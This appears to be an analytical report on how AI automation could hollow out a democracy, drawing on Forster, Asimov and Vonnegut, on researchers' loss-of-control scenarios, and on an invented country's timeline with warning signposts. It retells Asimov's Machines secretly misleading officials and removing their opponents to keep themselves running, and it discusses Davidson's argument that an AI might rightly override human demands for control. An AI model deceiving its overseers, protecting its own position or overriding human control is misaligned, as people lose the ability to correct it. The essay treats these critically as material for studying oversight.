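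Then beds all over the world stop appearing. As with England's exam grades, everybody notices the harm at once. Forster's crowd is just as angry, but it looks for a man who is trying to make himself king, and there isn't one. The committee finally admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and the public wants it repaired, but nobody knows how. The Machine stops, and the people who depend on it die.

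They had also given up their way out some years earlier, when the Central Committee abolished the respirators they used to visit the surface and only a few lecturers objected. Vashti's son Kuno had once found his own way up, and the committee threatened him with "Homelessness", or expulsion to the surface, as he tells her in HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (5)*. Forster leaves some hope in the people Kuno met there, who live without the Machine. Nobody in the story votes, and Forster mourns the loss of bodily life and direct experience more than any loss of self-government.

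Forster's account of lost knowledge is realistic, and Sweden's pensions ministry wrote its handbook to guard against such a loss. But a Swedish minister who lost her experts could hire others from a university or a neighbouring country. Forster rules this out by giving the whole world one Machine.

### Machines that hide their reasons

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), four Machines plan the world economy, one for each region, and the system seems to work almost perfectly. As Deseret News (2026) retells it, the year is 2052, and famine and unemployment have disappeared. Stephen Byerley holds the highest office, World Co-ordinator, with a deputy in each region. The deputy in Shanghai admits that his job is largely a "sinecure", a post with a title and little to do. Officials follow the Machines' advice because it has served them well.

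But small things are going wrong. The steel industry has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a food plant has laid off workers. Byerley can't have the Machines checked, because engineers used one artificial brain to design a more complicated one and repeated this ten times, and no human can follow the result. He has someone ask a Machine about the steel, and it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

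Byerley suspects a group called the Society for Humanity, which includes industrialists who hate taking orders from a Machine. He thinks they ignore its advice to discredit it, and he wants to outlaw the group and make executives swear that they don't belong to it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that disobedience can't be the cause, because the Machines allow for it:

instruction = best output ÷ (1 + expected deviation)

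Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best output is 100,000 tonnes of steel and a director always makes 10 per cent more than he is told. The Machine tells him to make about 90,900 tonnes, so he produces 100,000 and believes he has rebelled. Drivers who ignored the 55 mph limit gave Congress a reason to reconsider it, but the director's disobedience only gives the Machine the information it needs to cancel the effect. The method depends on predictable disobedience, because if the director varied his output at random, the Machine could correct for him only on average.

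Calvin concludes that the Machines are causing the errors deliberately. Asimov's robots must protect people from harm, and the Machines have extended this rule to humanity as a whole. The Machines calculate that humanity would be harmed most by losing them, so they gently remove their opponents from positions of influence. One Society member loses his factory to a competitor and takes a less important job at the new plant. The Machines keep this secret because knowing it would hurt people's pride.

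Francisco Villafranca, an engineer on the canal, also belongs to the Society. After a cave-in, he insisted that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. The regional deputy assumed he was making excuses and offered him a more junior post. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth. British subpostmasters were in a similar position when their word conflicted with Horizon's figures.

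Byerley has no way to test Calvin's theory, because it takes good results to mean that the Machines are working and bad results to mean that they have a reason he can't know. He therefore couldn't tell a broken Machine from a wise one. Calvin admits that she is guessing from long experience. A minister who accepted such a guess about real software would probably be excusing an ordinary fault.

Byerley finds Calvin's conclusion horrible, but she thinks it may be wonderful, and Asimov gives her the last word. She argues that people never controlled their future, because economic forces, the climate and war always had more power over them. Her argument is fair up to a point, but the Machines, unlike the climate, single out people who object to them and take away their jobs.

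### An election with one voter

Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", collected in *Robot Dreams*, is about elections. In its America of 2008, politicians still make speeches and columnists still argue over which state will be decisive, but only one person votes. A giant computer, Multivac, already has most of the information it needs to settle every election, and it picks the most representative citizen to supply the rest. Only men between twenty and sixty are eligible, so the odds against any one of them being picked are about 50 million to one.

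For this election, Isaac Asimov's fictional computer Multivac picks Norman Muller, a shop clerk from Indiana. He answers questions for three hours but never chooses a candidate. Afterwards he remembers only one question, about the price of eggs, which he didn't know. According to The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, the government introduced the system to end partisan politics and wasteful spending. Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013) says Multivac still needs a human because it can't measure some social influences. Muller dreads the responsibility at first but ends up proud of it. The narrator says the nation has exercised its "free, untrammeled franchise" through him.

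The joke is on both the computer and the citizens who let it take over. The Forward's essayist sees in it Asimov's impatience with an uninformed public. Yet if Multivac's estimates are accurate, the winner is the person a full vote would have chosen, and policy could follow public opinion as closely as before.

Nobody can check whether Multivac's estimates are accurate. Pollsters can compare their estimates with the vote count on election night, but Multivac's operators have no count, so its model could diverge from public opinion for decades without anyone being able to prove it. Muller's interview would hardly help, since it records only one man's answers and the computer interprets them. He resembles what Bagehot called a dignified part of the constitution, because he gives people a reason to accept a decision made elsewhere.

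Asimov was less comfortable with the idea twenty years later. In his *The Life and Times of Multivac* (1975), which Creative Computing (1976) reprinted, the machine lets people say whatever they like because talk is unimportant, and it prevents or punishes only acts. It equates human happiness with accepting its rule. People still have a Congress, but its approval matters much less than Multivac's. This is a better picture of a hollowed-out democracy than a state that censors its critics, because someone who checked only for censorship would miss the problem.

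### A revolt that repairs the machines

The hero of that story, Bakst, finds a weak point in Multivac's network and shuts it down. His friends had complained about the machine for years, but when he tells them they are free, they stare at him in silence, and he asks whether this isn't what they wanted.

Kurt Vonnegut had already ended a revolt in a similar way in his first novel, *Player Piano* (1952). Americans in the novel elect a handsome president, Jonathan Lynn, who reads out the speeches he is given. EPICAC XIV, a computer in the Carlsbad Caverns in New Mexico, works out how many engineers the country needs, and how many refrigerators and other goods. Other machines sort people by their test scores. Those who score badly can join the army or a public works corps that has little useful work to do.

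Nobody in the novel goes hungry. An official explains that the state taxes the part of industry's income that once went to labour, and redistributes it. This is something like the token tax, seven decades early, but the citizens are still miserable because they no longer feel that anybody needs them. Vonnegut doesn't explain why a government with so little use for its people keeps providing for them, and the theory of the rentier state gives reason to doubt that it would.

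The rebels call themselves the Ghost Shirt Society, after the Native Americans who hoped that sacred shirts would stop bullets. They briefly take the city of Ilium, where the crowd smashes useful and useless machines alike. Soon afterwards the leaders find a happy crowd watching a gifted mechanic repair a vending machine that sells an orange drink hardly anyone liked. The leaders then surrender.

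Many readers take the scene as a claim that people will always rebuild whatever enslaves them. A less gloomy reading is that the mechanic, who had lost his job by inventing a device that did it, enjoys using a skill the old system had made worthless. On that reading, the rebels' mistake was to attack machines in general when people mainly wanted useful work. They also had no plan for running the city without the machines, and no fallback like the teachers' predictions that England had.

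### An agency that slows government down

Frank Herbert took the opposite approach in several stories and two novels about a Bureau of Sabotage. In *Whipping Star* (1970), well-meaning reformers had once removed nearly all delay from government. Officials could conceive and pass a law within an hour and spend the money for it within a fortnight. Nobody had time to see whether one change worked before the next arrived. A few people began to obstruct the government illegally, and their group later became a bureau with the legal power to interfere in other agencies' work.

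Herbert's government is made up of humans and aliens, not machines, so the stories treat speed as a problem separate from automation. A ministry that quadrupled its output of bills would overwhelm a parliamentary committee whether clerks or software had written them. Herbert plainly sides with the bureau, whose best agent, Jorj McKie, is his hero. His idea resembles the case for keeping enforcement inefficient, but it gives the job of slowing government to a public body instead of leaving it to chance.

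But delay also harms people. A saboteur who held up the housing office would hurt the families waiting for an answer, and people wrongly convicted because of Horizon needed the government to act faster. Somebody also has to choose what to obstruct, and an agency could use that power to help its friends. Denmark's advance votes on its retirement age bring some of the same benefit without a saboteur.

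### What the stories have in common

| Story | Do people consent? | What is hidden? | Who understands the system? | What happens to resistance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Stops* | Most revere the Machine | How many others have complained | Nobody | The authorities expel rebels to the surface |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | They accept advice, but don't know that the Machines steer them | The Machines' aims | Nobody, though Calvin guesses | Opponents quietly lose their influence |
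| "Franchise" | Apparently | How Multivac interprets the answers | Perhaps its engineers | Hardly anyone resists |
| *Player Piano* | They vote for a president with no real power | Very little | The engineers | Rebels win a city and then lose heart |
| Bureau of Sabotage | They once welcomed efficient government | Some of the saboteurs' work | Officials, but too late to react | It becomes a branch of government |

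Secrecy is essential only in "The Evitable Conflict". Vonnegut's citizens know that a computer plans the economy, but this doesn't help them. This suggests that publishing how a system works would be a weak remedy if people couldn't change it. The officials also lose control whether the machines work superbly or break down.

Recent scenarios by AI researchers share several assumptions with these stories. One is that comfort keeps people from objecting, as in the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Another is that automation acts as a single system. In practice, US agencies run many separate AI systems, and a fault in one need not affect the others. Systems that share a supplier or a model would be closer to Forster's Machine, so the number of independent suppliers may be worth recording.

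The stories also leave out most of the kinds of people who corrected real systems. No court like the one in The Hague declares Multivac's legal basis invalid, and no journalist spends years investigating the faults in Vashti's music. The reason may be artistic, since a plot about one lonely dissenter is easier to follow than a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters. But the omission makes permanent control look easier than it seems from the record. An author could test the idea more severely by adding a stubborn lawyer and seeing whether the machine kept control.

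### Why a vivid story is not a likely one

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a cause they could picture, which seems to have led them to overestimate the probability.

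A novel does this on a much larger scale. Readers of Vashti's complaint may find it easier to imagine a ministry that ignores everyone than one that loses some letters and answers the rest. The scene is still useful if it makes them ask where complaints to a real benefits office go. That office's records can then show how many complaints reached an official and how many led to a change.

The similarity between so many writers' imagined futures also adds little evidence, because the writers read one another. Vonnegut cheerfully admitted taking the plot of *Player Piano* from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which he believed Huxley had taken from Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, so the three novels are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

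## The scenario step by step, and where it can branch

AI researchers have also written stories about a slow loss of control, mostly to argue about its causes. Few are about a single democracy, but they describe many of the mechanisms that a story about one would need.

### The researchers' scenarios

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a catastrophe that begins slowly, as machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure". He doubts that it would begin with one powerful, malicious machine surprising its makers. For example, reported crimes are easier to count than actual ones, so software used to lower the count might make crimes harder to report. In the more violent second part of the scenario, training produces systems that tend to expand their own influence, eventually causing a breakdown. Christiano adds in the comments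 that the slow phase could be short in calendar time, and that he thinks people will more likely than not avoid catastrophe.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, told three versions of a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the first, companies automate their managers before their engineers. In the second, they start with the engineers, and in the third, banks automate too. Because firms that automate less fall behind, every version leads to companies that no government can stop, and eventually to human extinction. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and she catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep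 one member away. Similarly, a rule for all ministries might work better than persuading one minister to buy less software.

In the version with automated banks, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract business and grow rich. Stricter countries loosen theirs too or lose importance. All of this can happen even if the software obeys its instructions. A company's board could tell its software to stop asking for approval because its rivals had already done so, and a minister could do the same to clear a backlog.

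Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to states. In the milder future they describe, which they call relative disempowerment, services improve while people lose influence. Politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Under absolute disempowerment, the state treats human input as a source of error or a security risk, and people struggle to keep basic freedoms. A hollowed-out democracy is a case of relative disempowerment. The claim that it would progress to the absolute kind needs further argument, because a government could ignore its citizens for decades without turning hostile.

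Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described an American version in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025. In it, elections continue, but small groups in each party pick the candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering voters better handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This is closer to Crouch's post-democracy than to a state that nobody can steer, because the oligarchs could still change course.

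In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine a case much nearer to a housing office, in which AI agents (programs that act on their own for long periods) check benefit claims for the authorities while other agents apply on citizens' behalf. Suppose one agency's software wrongly labels a woman as high-risk. Other agencies receive the label without the data behind it and treat it as a fact, like her age. Their models learned from similar data, so they often give the same result, and each match looks like independent confirmation. She faces more checks and stops applying. If enough people do the same, officials may mistake the drop in claims for a drop in need and cut the budget. Darius and colleagues know of no welfare system that uses such a network yet, but they based the case on known faults in simpler systems, including SyRI and Robodebt.

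Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to explain why a government might not recover. The paper imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any mental work). Information systems amplify whatever causes the most outrage, so governments keep moving money and experts from prevention to the latest crisis. After a few decades nobody is left who could do the long-term work, and rebuilding that skill looks wasteful when AI is cheaper. The values that officials built into the systems at the start stay in force even if the public's values change. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have better ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on assumptions about a world that doesn't exist, so they are weak evidence about timing.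 The mechanism is easier to believe, because offices do lose skills that nobody uses.

### A storyline for an invented country

Velmark is an invented parliamentary democracy of ten million people that votes every four years. Its story is a construction to show how these mechanisms could fit together, and none of its numbers is a forecast. It assumes the following:

- AI can do most of a caseworker's desk work by 2029 and nearly all office work by 2038, at falling cost and without a sudden leap.
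- The software mostly does what its buyers ask, and no system tries to seize power.
- No party wants to end democracy, so the hostile successor in Peterson's model never takes office.
- One supplier wins most of the state's contracts, and AI firms pay their taxes in Velmark.
- Courts and newspapers stay free, but no single error hurts a large part of the electorate at once.

Velmark's benefits office receives 2.4 million claims a year, and a trained official can decide 1,000 of them by hand. The last row of the table divides the number of claims by the number the remaining officials could decide by hand.

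| | Start, 2026 | End of assistance, 2030 | End of default, 2034 | End of dependence, 2039 | Lost alternatives, 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit decisions that software settles | 5% | 20% | 75% | 95% | 99% |
| State revenue from taxes on wages | 50% | 49% | 43% | 30% | 18% |
| Appeals that a person hears | 100% | 95% | 40% | 10% | 3% |
| Officials who can decide a claim by hand | 2,400 | 2,000 | 900 | 200 | 20 |
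| Time they would need for one year's claims | 1 year | 1.2 years | 2.7 years | 12 years | 120 years |

#### Assistance, 2027 to 2030

Rents rise, and 80,000 families are waiting to hear about housing support. The benefits office buys software that reads each application and drafts a decision for an official to check and sign. The average wait falls from eleven weeks to two. An official can accept a draft with one click but must give a written reason to change it. Officials change 12 per cent of drafts in the first year and 3 per cent in 2030. The software may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading, and nobody redoes a sample by hand to find out.

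In 2029 a parliamentary committee asks to run the housing ministry's cost model before voting on a bill. The ministry sends a summary instead and says the model is the supplier's trade secret. The committee has a full agenda and accepts this. The scenario could branch here. If the committee held up the bill until it got the model, it would set a precedent, and its staff would learn to use the ministry's data.

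#### Default, 2031 to 2034

The finance minister needs savings, so from 2031 a draft takes effect automatically unless an official stops it within two days, and the office lets 1,100 caseworkers leave without replacing them. At €70,000 each, that saves €77 million a year. This is another branch point, since the office could have automated just as much while keeping enough trained people to run the service by hand. The opposition wins the 2032 election but keeps the arrangement because waits are short and rehiring would be expensive.

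In 2033 a second program takes over first appeals. A person now hears a case only if the applicant appeals again, and most applicants give up before then. The opposition could have kept a person hearing first appeals, and that person might have noticed the same complaint recurring.

The model makes most of its mistakes with lodgers and people who move often. Many are young, poor or foreign, and few vote. If the mistakes had affected homeowners or pensioners, members of parliament would have heard about them within weeks. The benefits office also shares its risk labels with the tax and employment offices. Claims fall by 15 per cent, and the housing minister announces that need has fallen.

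#### Dependence, 2035 to 2039

Software now does most of the country's office work, and wages shrink as a share of the economy. The state grows richer on company taxes. In 2035 parliament debates a law that would give every citizen a fixed share of this revenue, but decides to keep allocating the money through the yearly budget. A year later the government closes half of its adult colleges because they no longer raise wage tax revenue enough to cover their cost. The police and the tax authority sign contracts with the same supplier.

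In 2037 a court rules that the housing model unlawfully penalises lodgers. The judge asks how the office would manage without the model, and learns that its 400 remaining trained officials would need six years to decide one year's claims. She lets the model keep running while the supplier corrects it.

The supplier's contract comes up for renewal in 2038. Only the supplier bids, because a rival would need years of case records that the supplier keeps in its own format, and the government signs for ten more years. In earlier contracts, the government could have split the work between two companies and required regular tests of working without the software.

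#### Lost alternatives, 2040 to 2044

A party that promises to bring back human caseworkers wins the 2040 election, and the new housing minister intends to keep the promise. She would have to train more than 2,000 people, but the last handbook dates from 2033 and the supplier has updated the model hundreds of times since. The tax office and the courts have also built their own systems around the model's results. In 2042 she finds a second supplier, which trains its model on the old one's decisions and gets nearly the same answers. Parliament amends the law to help lodgers. The minister receives an automatic report that the software applies the amendment, but nobody in her ministry can check it. When a family of lodgers applies again in 2044, they get the same answer as before.

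The 2040 stage is probably the least plausible part of the scenario. A minister with a majority could scrap the assessment and pay a flat amount by family size, which a handful of officials could run much as Estonia runs its child benefit. Some families would get too much and others too little, but the office would no longer depend on the model. The scenario therefore holds only if she finds a flat payment too expensive or too unfair to accept. Police work and tax collection have no such simple substitute, so lock-in is more plausible there than in housing support.

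The speed of AI progress matters mainly because it affects how many elections take place before dependence is complete. Velmark holds three before that happens in 2039. If every stage went three times as fast, it would happen in 2031, after only one election. But governments can't sign contracts or retire staff three times as fast just because the software improves, so the state would probably change more slowly than private firms.

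### Two other courses from the same start

#### A scandal that brings correction

Velmark is the same country until the spring of 2032, when an update begins to count heating included in the rent as income. Six months before an election, 180,000 households, many of them pensioner households, lose part of their support in the same week. They compare letters, call newspapers and find out that they all lost it for the same reason.

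The minister stops decisions from taking effect automatically. The office still has 1,500 trained officials, who can decide 125,000 claims a month. They redo the affected cases in about six weeks while the software handles new ones. The next parliament gives its committees access to the model and requires a person to hear every appeal. The software's share of decisions drops from about half to 30 per cent, then climbs back to 60 per cent by 2044 because people don't want to go back to waiting eleven weeks.

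If the same error happened in 2039, the public would be just as angry, but 200 officials would need almost eleven months to redo the cases. If it hit 3,000 lodgers instead of 180,000 households, officials could repair the damage in any year, but there would probably be no scandal. This course therefore takes some luck, since the software has to fail visibly while people can still replace it.

Darius and colleagues also think that correcting such a system requires organised public protest, because individual complaints are often too weak to fix a fault that several agencies share. But they expect agencies to resist. Admitting a failure means paying for audits, retraining and perhaps a new system, so officials have a reason to treat critics as a nuisance.

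#### Stable automation under control

In this branch Velmark automates almost as much as in the main storyline, and software settles 90 per cent of decisions by 2044. The difference is the law parliament passes in 2029. The benefits office must keep 600 trained officials, who decide randomly chosen claims by hand all year and publish how often the software got those claims wrong. Two suppliers share the work. One region runs without the software for a week every year, and parliament's research staff can test the model on records with the names removed.

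The 600 officials cost €42 million a year, or €17.50 per claim. In an emergency they could decide a quarter of all claims, enough to cover families about to lose their homes. The sum is small for a state but hard to defend, because each year without a failure makes the officials look unnecessary. Sahoo proposes protecting such spending with budgets that only a supermajority can change, and accepts that this wastes money in quiet years.

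Hadshar suggests in the interview with Qureshi that several branches of government should have the best AI, so that none of them outpaces the others. She also worries that many safeguards would only move power around. Government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for a government to abuse its own. Giving parliament its own AI tools seems less prone to this problem than most safeguards, provided the supplier doesn't also work for the ministries.

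It is unclear whether such a balance would last. Carl Shulman argues in a comment on Christiano's post that it is unstable, because people with fairly reliable AI will use it to repair the damage, while people who have lost the power to repair it will go on to lose nearly everything. He can also imagine some countries keeping control while others don't. Critch's laxer countries would put pressure on Velmark too, but more on some institutions than on others. A housing office can be somewhat slow because it doesn't compete with foreign housing offices, but an army, or a tax authority pursuing companies that can move abroad, can't be nearly as slow.

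Wages provide only 18 per cent of revenue in this branch too. By 2044, citizens therefore depend on working elections and courts, with little economic leverage to fall back on. Redistribution wouldn't restore that leverage because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, a state that hands out wealth from AI gains economic power over the people who receive it.

### Signposts

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking political measures such as the complexity of legislation and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security. They don't say where the dangerous thresholds lie, and nobody else seems to know. The warning values below are therefore judgements, chosen to leave a government time to act.

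| Branch point in Velmark | Signpost | Warning value | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does parliament have its own access to data and models? (2029) | Government cost estimates that parliament's staff have rerun with the ministry's data | None in a year | Committee reports |
| Does the office keep a manual fallback? (2031) | Time its trained staff would need to decide one year's cases | More than 2 years | Staff numbers and caseloads in the agency's annual reports |
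| Do appeals reach a person who can change the result? (2033) | Share of appeals that a person decides | Below 50% | Ombudsman reports and court statistics, such as the UK's quarterly figures on tribunals |
| Do errors fall on voters who are heard? (2033) | A disadvantaged group's share of wrong decisions, divided by its share of users | Above 2 | Ombudsman and audit reports |
| Does revenue leave wages? (2035) | Share of tax revenue from personal income tax and social contributions | A fall of 10 percentage points in five years | The OECD's yearly *Revenue Statistics* |
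| Can the government switch the system off? (2038) | Time since the service last ran without it, and the number of bids at renewal | More than 2 years, or a single bid | Audit reports, and the EU's public tender database |

Several of these figures already exist. For example, the Australian ombudsman's data on unlawful benefit cancellations give a ratio of about 2.9 for Indigenous people. For revenue, the fall matters more than the level, because countries tax wages to very different degrees. The revenue measure is also approximate, because personal income tax includes some tax on investments. The staffing signpost would be harder to measure, since an annual report may give the number of employees but not how many could still decide a case unaided.

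In Velmark, anyone collecting the figures would have seen every signpost except revenue reach its warning value by 2034, three years before the court ruling. But many real parliaments have probably never rerun a ministry's model, and few agencies are likely to practise working without their software, so those two warnings mean little in a country where officials still decide most cases themselves. The Dutch and British governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, which can help a reader judge how much is decided by software.

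Some remedies also take longer than others. A parliament could pass a law on access to data within months, and a ministry could put people back on appeals within a year or two. Training a thousand caseworkers takes longer and requires experienced colleagues to teach them, so a government that can respond to only one warning should probably start with its staff.

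## Whether voters would notice and reverse it

In Velmark, a party that promised to bring back human caseworkers won power only after the benefits office had lost nearly everyone who could do the work. Several critics of Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters in a real democracy would wait so long.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which the AI researcher Tom Davidson describes as his rough notes, makes the fullest case that people could notice a gradual loss of influence and respond to it. Davidson argues that if an AI or a group of people tried to seize power, it might be too late to respond once the danger was obvious, and the attackers would fight back. But people who lose influence slowly can watch it happen, learn how it works and use AI to help them respond, so he thinks most work on the problem can wait until it appears.

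Davidson also expects people with formal power to keep it if AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what the people responsible for it want. A president could ask an honest AI whether her plans would make her lose control of the state, and change them if the answer was yes. If leaders had to act together, he thinks they probably could, because only a few countries and companies are at the front of AI development.

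Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, took a similar view in an exchange about the paper. If developers can make AI follow their intentions at little extra cost, he expects shareholders, board members and officials to use it to protect their own positions. They wouldn't need to cooperate, since each would have a selfish reason to keep power. Another critic asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the state spent its wealth on useless AI projects.

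Much of this responds to the claim that all of humanity could lose control. Hollowing out one democracy takes much less, because its voters may lose control while a president and a few company directors keep theirs. To reverse this loss, voters would have to notice it, find a party that offered something else, and elect a government that could deliver it. Handing decisions to capable, loyal AI might not be a loss, however.

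### Noticing the loss

Voters would notice if they were starving, but it is less clear whether they would notice losing influence while services improved. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that this milder period could last a long time. Most goods and services would get cheaper, and politicians with AI advisers might even represent voters better in the short run. A voter who judged her government by its results would have no complaint, and would discover that she had lost control only when she wanted it to do something different.

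Davidson hopes that honest AI advisers would warn people earlier. To test this view, he made the strongest case he could against it. Companies might stop selling frank AI on certain subjects because its answers made them look bad. Customers might prefer flattery, and governments might want advice that justified what they were already doing. If somebody with a more honest AI gave a warning, others would treat it as a political attack. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts that the risk is large. He argues that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, which may make it truthful elsewhere too, and that the companies' own employees would want to know the truth.

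A reply to his notes points out that political leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers. It cites the researcher Steve Byrnes's idea of a "conservation of wisdom", which is roughly that an AI built to satisfy people's wishes won't give them good judgement they never wanted. For example, a housing minister who asks how to shorten the queue will get a good answer, but an obedient AI adviser may not tell her which families have wrongly lost their support if she never asks.

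This reply is stronger for a dictatorship than for a democracy, where other people can question the AI too. An opposition member or a journalist with the same AI would have good reason to look for those families. But they would need the ministry's records to find the families, so honest AI would help much less in a country that kept such records closed.

### What American voters reacted to in 2026

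The November 2026 US midterms are a partial test of whether voters react to AI. That spring, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quoted an analyst who expected AI to be "background music", adding to economic worries without dominating the campaign. About half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

He was roughly right, although the polls seem to disagree about how much AI mattered. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll and a Gallup poll in which AI came near the bottom of voters' concerns. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC News exit poll in which AI looks much more important.

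| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Which issue matters most to your vote for Congress? | Less than 1% chose AI and data centres |
| Gallup | How do 11 issues rank? | AI and data centres came 10th, ahead of climate change |
| NBC News exit poll | How much did data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% "crucial", another 33% "major" |
| NBC News exit poll | Would you oppose a new data centre in your community? | 76% would |

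These answers are compatible, because a voter can care about data centres but care more about her rent. The exit poll result is also less striking than it sounds, because when CBS News (2026) asked about corruption and the cost of living, about nine in ten voters called each a major factor.

Local votes were much more decisive. The side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 ballot contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules.

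People mostly objected to what a data centre would do to their town. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent opposed having one nearby, including 52 per cent of Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), which includes the researchers' account, gives the reasons people wrote down. Twenty-eight per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

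Data centres are easy to oppose because everyone can see them. None of these questions concerned software that decides benefit claims or drafts laws, so the polls are poor evidence that voters would notice a change inside a ministry. They do suggest that voters would be suspicious of such a change if they noticed it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported an exit poll in which most voters expected AI to do more harm than good. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at an event that Mills covered that voters weren't angry about any one use of AI but felt that the world was spinning faster and "less and less in their control". No one else in these reports comes as close to describing a loss of control, but this is one campaign adviser's impression.

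### Finding a party that offers something else

The critic who expected politicians to campaign on the issue has fairly good evidence for his view. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both made data centres central to their campaigns and won. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded political groups backing the AI industry struggled to turn their spending into victories. Some Republicans changed their position as opposition grew. Greg Abbott, the Texas governor whom Hinojosa defeated, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but by election day he had promised to stop issuing permits for new data centres.

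Whether the issue won many votes is less clear. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 to 25 per cent, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But President Trump had promoted data centres loudly, so some people may have turned against them because they disliked him. Candidates thought the issue could win votes and competed over it, which matters more for this argument than how many votes it won.

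Parties can also offer a different way of using AI. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers describes how a new party called Team Mirai used an AI chatbot to listen to voters before Japan's 2026 lower house election.

Competition between parties could work less well if most people lived on payments from the state. Duvenaud compares such citizens to baby birds, because food for one means less for the others. A party that promised more to lodgers might have to promise less to homeowners, and each group would have a reason to keep the other quiet. He admits that the argument isn't decisive, because people could also unite to demand a larger total. Still, this rivalry could make it harder to build a majority out of many small groups with different complaints.

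### Carrying out the promise

Duvenaud's main doubt is whether the party voters elect could slow automation. He expects every politician to claim to be "pro-human" and to promise that AI will never take voters' jobs. But any party that wins will face rivals abroad that automate faster, and it won't have a workable way to slow down. Disappointed voters will then elect another party that makes the same promise and faces the same problem.

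Texas had a small version of this problem. After Governor Abbott announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres, an automatic system kept issuing some, much as Australia's software kept cancelling payments after parliament had changed the law. The campaign group Public Citizen noticed, and the state then shut the system down. Officials could do that because developers can wait for permits. Switching off a system that handles housing support would be harder, because families who need the support can't wait in the same way.

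The new Congress may find it harder to act, because Democrats will control both chambers but face a White House that prefers companies to regulate themselves. The Cato Institute expects more action from the states, where legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions. It is also unclear what voters want done. Brent Buchanan's Republican firm, Cygnal, polled them afterwards and found that they wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies, data centres, health insurers and drug companies. A new government could satisfy that wish with a law on electricity prices, without changing the benefits software.

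The EU has already written a human role into law by limiting fully automated decisions, and Australia has paid to restore one in its unemployment penalties. Such measures make a later reversal easier only if they preserve jobs for officials who can decide cases by themselves.

Duvenaud also thinks citizens could lose other ways of reacting when they most needed them. Most people can't block roads all day because they have jobs. If 30 or 40 per cent of them had nothing else to do, and AI helped them organise, he expects governments would find protest on that scale intolerable and restrict it. Governments have also had to let people move around freely so that they could get to work, and that reason would disappear.

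Wiblin pointed out a tension in this argument, which is that people would lose their political power by becoming such effective activists. In a democracy they would also be close to a majority of voters, and could elect a government that left them alone. The argument therefore seems to need a government that restricts protest before it loses an election, or one that ignores the result. That would be executive aggrandizement or a coup. A hollowed-out state would have less reason to stop the protests, because they could continue without changing anything.

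### When delegation may not be a loss

Davidson doubts that voters should always take decisions back from AI, even if they could. He describes people as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do better on every count. He argues that an AI might be right to see a human demand for control as a risk, just as an adult is right not to let a ten-year-old make big decisions. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people and match what they would have wanted, so he thinks refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake".

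If the AI is as good as he assumes, it is hard to answer this by pointing to results. A family that gets the right housing support in seconds is better off than one that waits eleven weeks for an official to get it wrong. Delegation could even give people more influence than they have now. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate, which would make direct democracy possible again. A nurse who works nights and has no time to read a housing bill could have her delegate read it and vote for her.

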